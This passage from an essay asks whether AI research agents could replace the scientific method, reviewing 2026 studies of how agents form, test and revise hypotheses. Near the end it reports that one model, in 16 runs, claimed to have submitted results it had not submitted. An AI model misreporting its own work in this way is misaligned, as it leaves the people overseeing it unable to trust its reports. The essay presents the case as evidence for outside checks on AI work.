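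Djajadikerta calls the result of relying on such systems "hypernormal science", in which predictions within existing theories keep improving but new kinds of question are rare. There is already some sign of this in a study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish more, but that their combined work covers a range of topics about 5% narrower.

Djajadikerta goes too far in claiming that an AI system trained on breeders' records could never discover the gene. Gregor Mendel inferred units of heredity in the 1860s from little more than counts of peas, such as 5,474 round seeds to 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of almost three to one. Mendel had bred the plants for that purpose, though, and ordinary farm records would have been much harder to interpret. A system that only has to predict more cases like those in its training data has little need for explanations, so how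 much a system explains will probably depend on whether it has to act in unfamiliar conditions.

### How AI research agents work now

Today's AI research agents, which plan and run experiments using software tools, provide the most direct evidence of how AI systems do science in practice. Developers often build the scientific method into them. *Mechanist* (2026), for instance, describes a system in which one agent proposes hypotheses, another runs experiments and a third checks the results. Because developers designed such a system to follow the method, the fact that it does so is weak evidence that it would choose to. What agents do when nobody prescribes each step is more informative.

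In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying metals in a solution and working out a hidden electrical circuit. They analysed the agents' written reasoning in a sample of runs. In 53% of the sampled runs, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it, and in 68% it ignored evidence it had gathered. It revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. On the two hardest kinds of task, the chance that an agent would succeed in all of four to six attempts fell below 5%.

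These figures are shares of all the runs, so a run in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis also counts as one without a revision. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) on routine procedures, where they may have had less need to weigh it. The analysis also relies on written reasoning, which can be incomplete. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

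A newer model also skipped parts of the scientific method. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, asked an agent running on GPT-5.5 to work out why certain compounds prefer particular crystal structures in a simulation. The agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. The researchers then gave the model a registry where it had to assign each hypothesis a probability and could change it only by attaching evidence. The model could mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below.

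With the registry, the model went through the whole cycle. For example, it gave one textbook-plausible explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. The comparison covered only three runs of each kind, and the first agent may have revised its conclusions without recording the change. *EvoSCM* (2026) similarly criticizes laboratory agents in general for typically keeping no explicit, revisable model of the underlying mechanisms.

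The registry didn't guarantee tough tests. Across three research tasks, the model never refuted a hypothesis to which it had first given a probability above 0.7. Either its confidence was justified or it didn't test those hypotheses hard enough, as people often don't with ideas they favour. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule and let them try other triples. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried triples that fit that guess, like 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any increasing numbers, so they could discover that their guess was too narrow only by trying a triple that broke it, such as 1, 2, 3.

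*Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses Wason's task to measure this bias in language models, by comparing how often the models try triples that break their guess with how often they try triples that fit it. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) points out that trying triples that fit isn't always a mistake, because if the guess is broader than the real rule, a triple that fits the guess can refute it.

Designing a test that separates two good hypotheses seems harder for models than interpreting the results. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave ten models 20 possible mechanisms for a simulated chemical reaction and five experiments to identify the right one. All ten were good at updating their lists of likely mechanisms. The weaker models had more trouble predicting how the remaining candidates would differ, and perhaps also choosing experiments to reveal the difference.

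In one case, a strong response proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, because one mechanism should then stall while two others kept going. A weaker response named the same candidate mechanisms but proposed adding some of the finished product, which had little bearing on the difference being tested. Telling the models to go through each step made their written predictions look better but didn't clearly improve their answers. The list of candidates was fixed, so the study didn't test whether the models could think of a mechanism nobody had suggested.

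The best recent models do much better at designing experiments. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, asked agents to measure how a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat. Each agent received a simulator and the data from one heating experiment, and could design four more. It had to give a range for each property that it was 95% sure contained the true value. In some tasks, unknown to the agent, the simulator left out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. These are the results for three models on those tasks:

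| Model | True value inside its range | Named the missing physics | Ran an experiment with gentle heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% |

One sample conducted heat better as it warmed up, but the simulator used a constant conductivity. Opus heated the sample hard every time and reported a conductivity of 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, where the simulator's error had little effect, and reported the true value of 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

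Opus nevertheless correctly predicted the result of a hidden measurement in every task with missing physics. A scientist who cared only about prediction, as Anderson recommended, would have had no reason to doubt its account of the material. With a higher reasoning setting, Opus gave a range that contained the true value 97% of the time. Advising it to widen its ranges made no difference.

An AI system would replace the scientific method only if it could reliably answer new questions without testing guesses against evidence, and none of these studies found a system that could. An agent that ignores evidence is doing science badly rather than replacing the method, and running a thousand simulations overnight only makes the method faster. In Weston and colleagues' study, the two most accurate models at default settings were also the most careful with their experiments. Kuroki and colleagues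 found that models with higher scores for experiment design usually identified more mechanisms, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Ríos-García and colleagues' results are a partial exception, because stronger models got more answers right but their reasoning patterns were not noticeably different.

These models may only be imitating the people whose writing they learned from, which is also a weakness of the evidence on shared concepts. The argument about X and Y doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to any reasoner that has to find out what causes what.

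### Which parts of the method could change

AI systems could drop some familiar rules of experimenting without much loss. One is the rule, taught to children in school, of changing one thing at a time, which statisticians have long known is often inefficient. Suppose a chemist wants to know how seven ingredients affect a reaction and can do only eight runs. If the chemist changes one ingredient at a time, seven of the runs are each compared with one standard run, so each effect is measured from just two runs. In a balanced design, each ingredient is present in four runs and absent in four, and every run helps to measure all seven effects. The random error is then half as large, provided the ingredients don't alter one another's effects. AI systems could use far more complicated designs, which people might struggle to follow, but they would still be experimenting.

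AI systems might more plausibly replace peer review. Usually, a few experts read a paper and send comments weeks or months later. AI systems could instead rerun the analysis, check the code and search for contradictory results as soon as another system shares its data. They might not write papers at all. Takahara and Mizoguchi's registry keeps a permanent record of every hypothesis, piece of evidence and change of belief, which another system could inspect directly. Scientists register their plans in advance to keep themselves from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results. They would have less need to do this if a system automatically recorded every analysis it ran.

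AI systems' work would still need some outside check. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that peer review, replication and reputational risk constrain human scientists but not AI agents. Agents' accounts of their own work can also be wrong. Opus, at its highest reasoning setting, failed to submit its results in 33 of Weston and colleagues' runs. In 16 of those 33, it wrote that it had submitted them or made a similar claim.

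Checks by copies of the same model would be much less useful than they look. If three independent reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 30% of the time, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time, whereas three copies that make the same mistakes will all miss it 30% of the time. AI systems would therefore have good reason to use reviewers with different designs or training, much as mathematicians ran the Riemann proof through several checkers written by different people.

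Replication is harder to give up than peer review, because it can catch errors that aren't in anyone's reasoning. A contaminated sample or a badly calibrated thermometer produces misleading data, and careful reasoning by the systems that use the data won't correct it. Finding the fault requires a new sample or a different thermometer, and preferably another laboratory.
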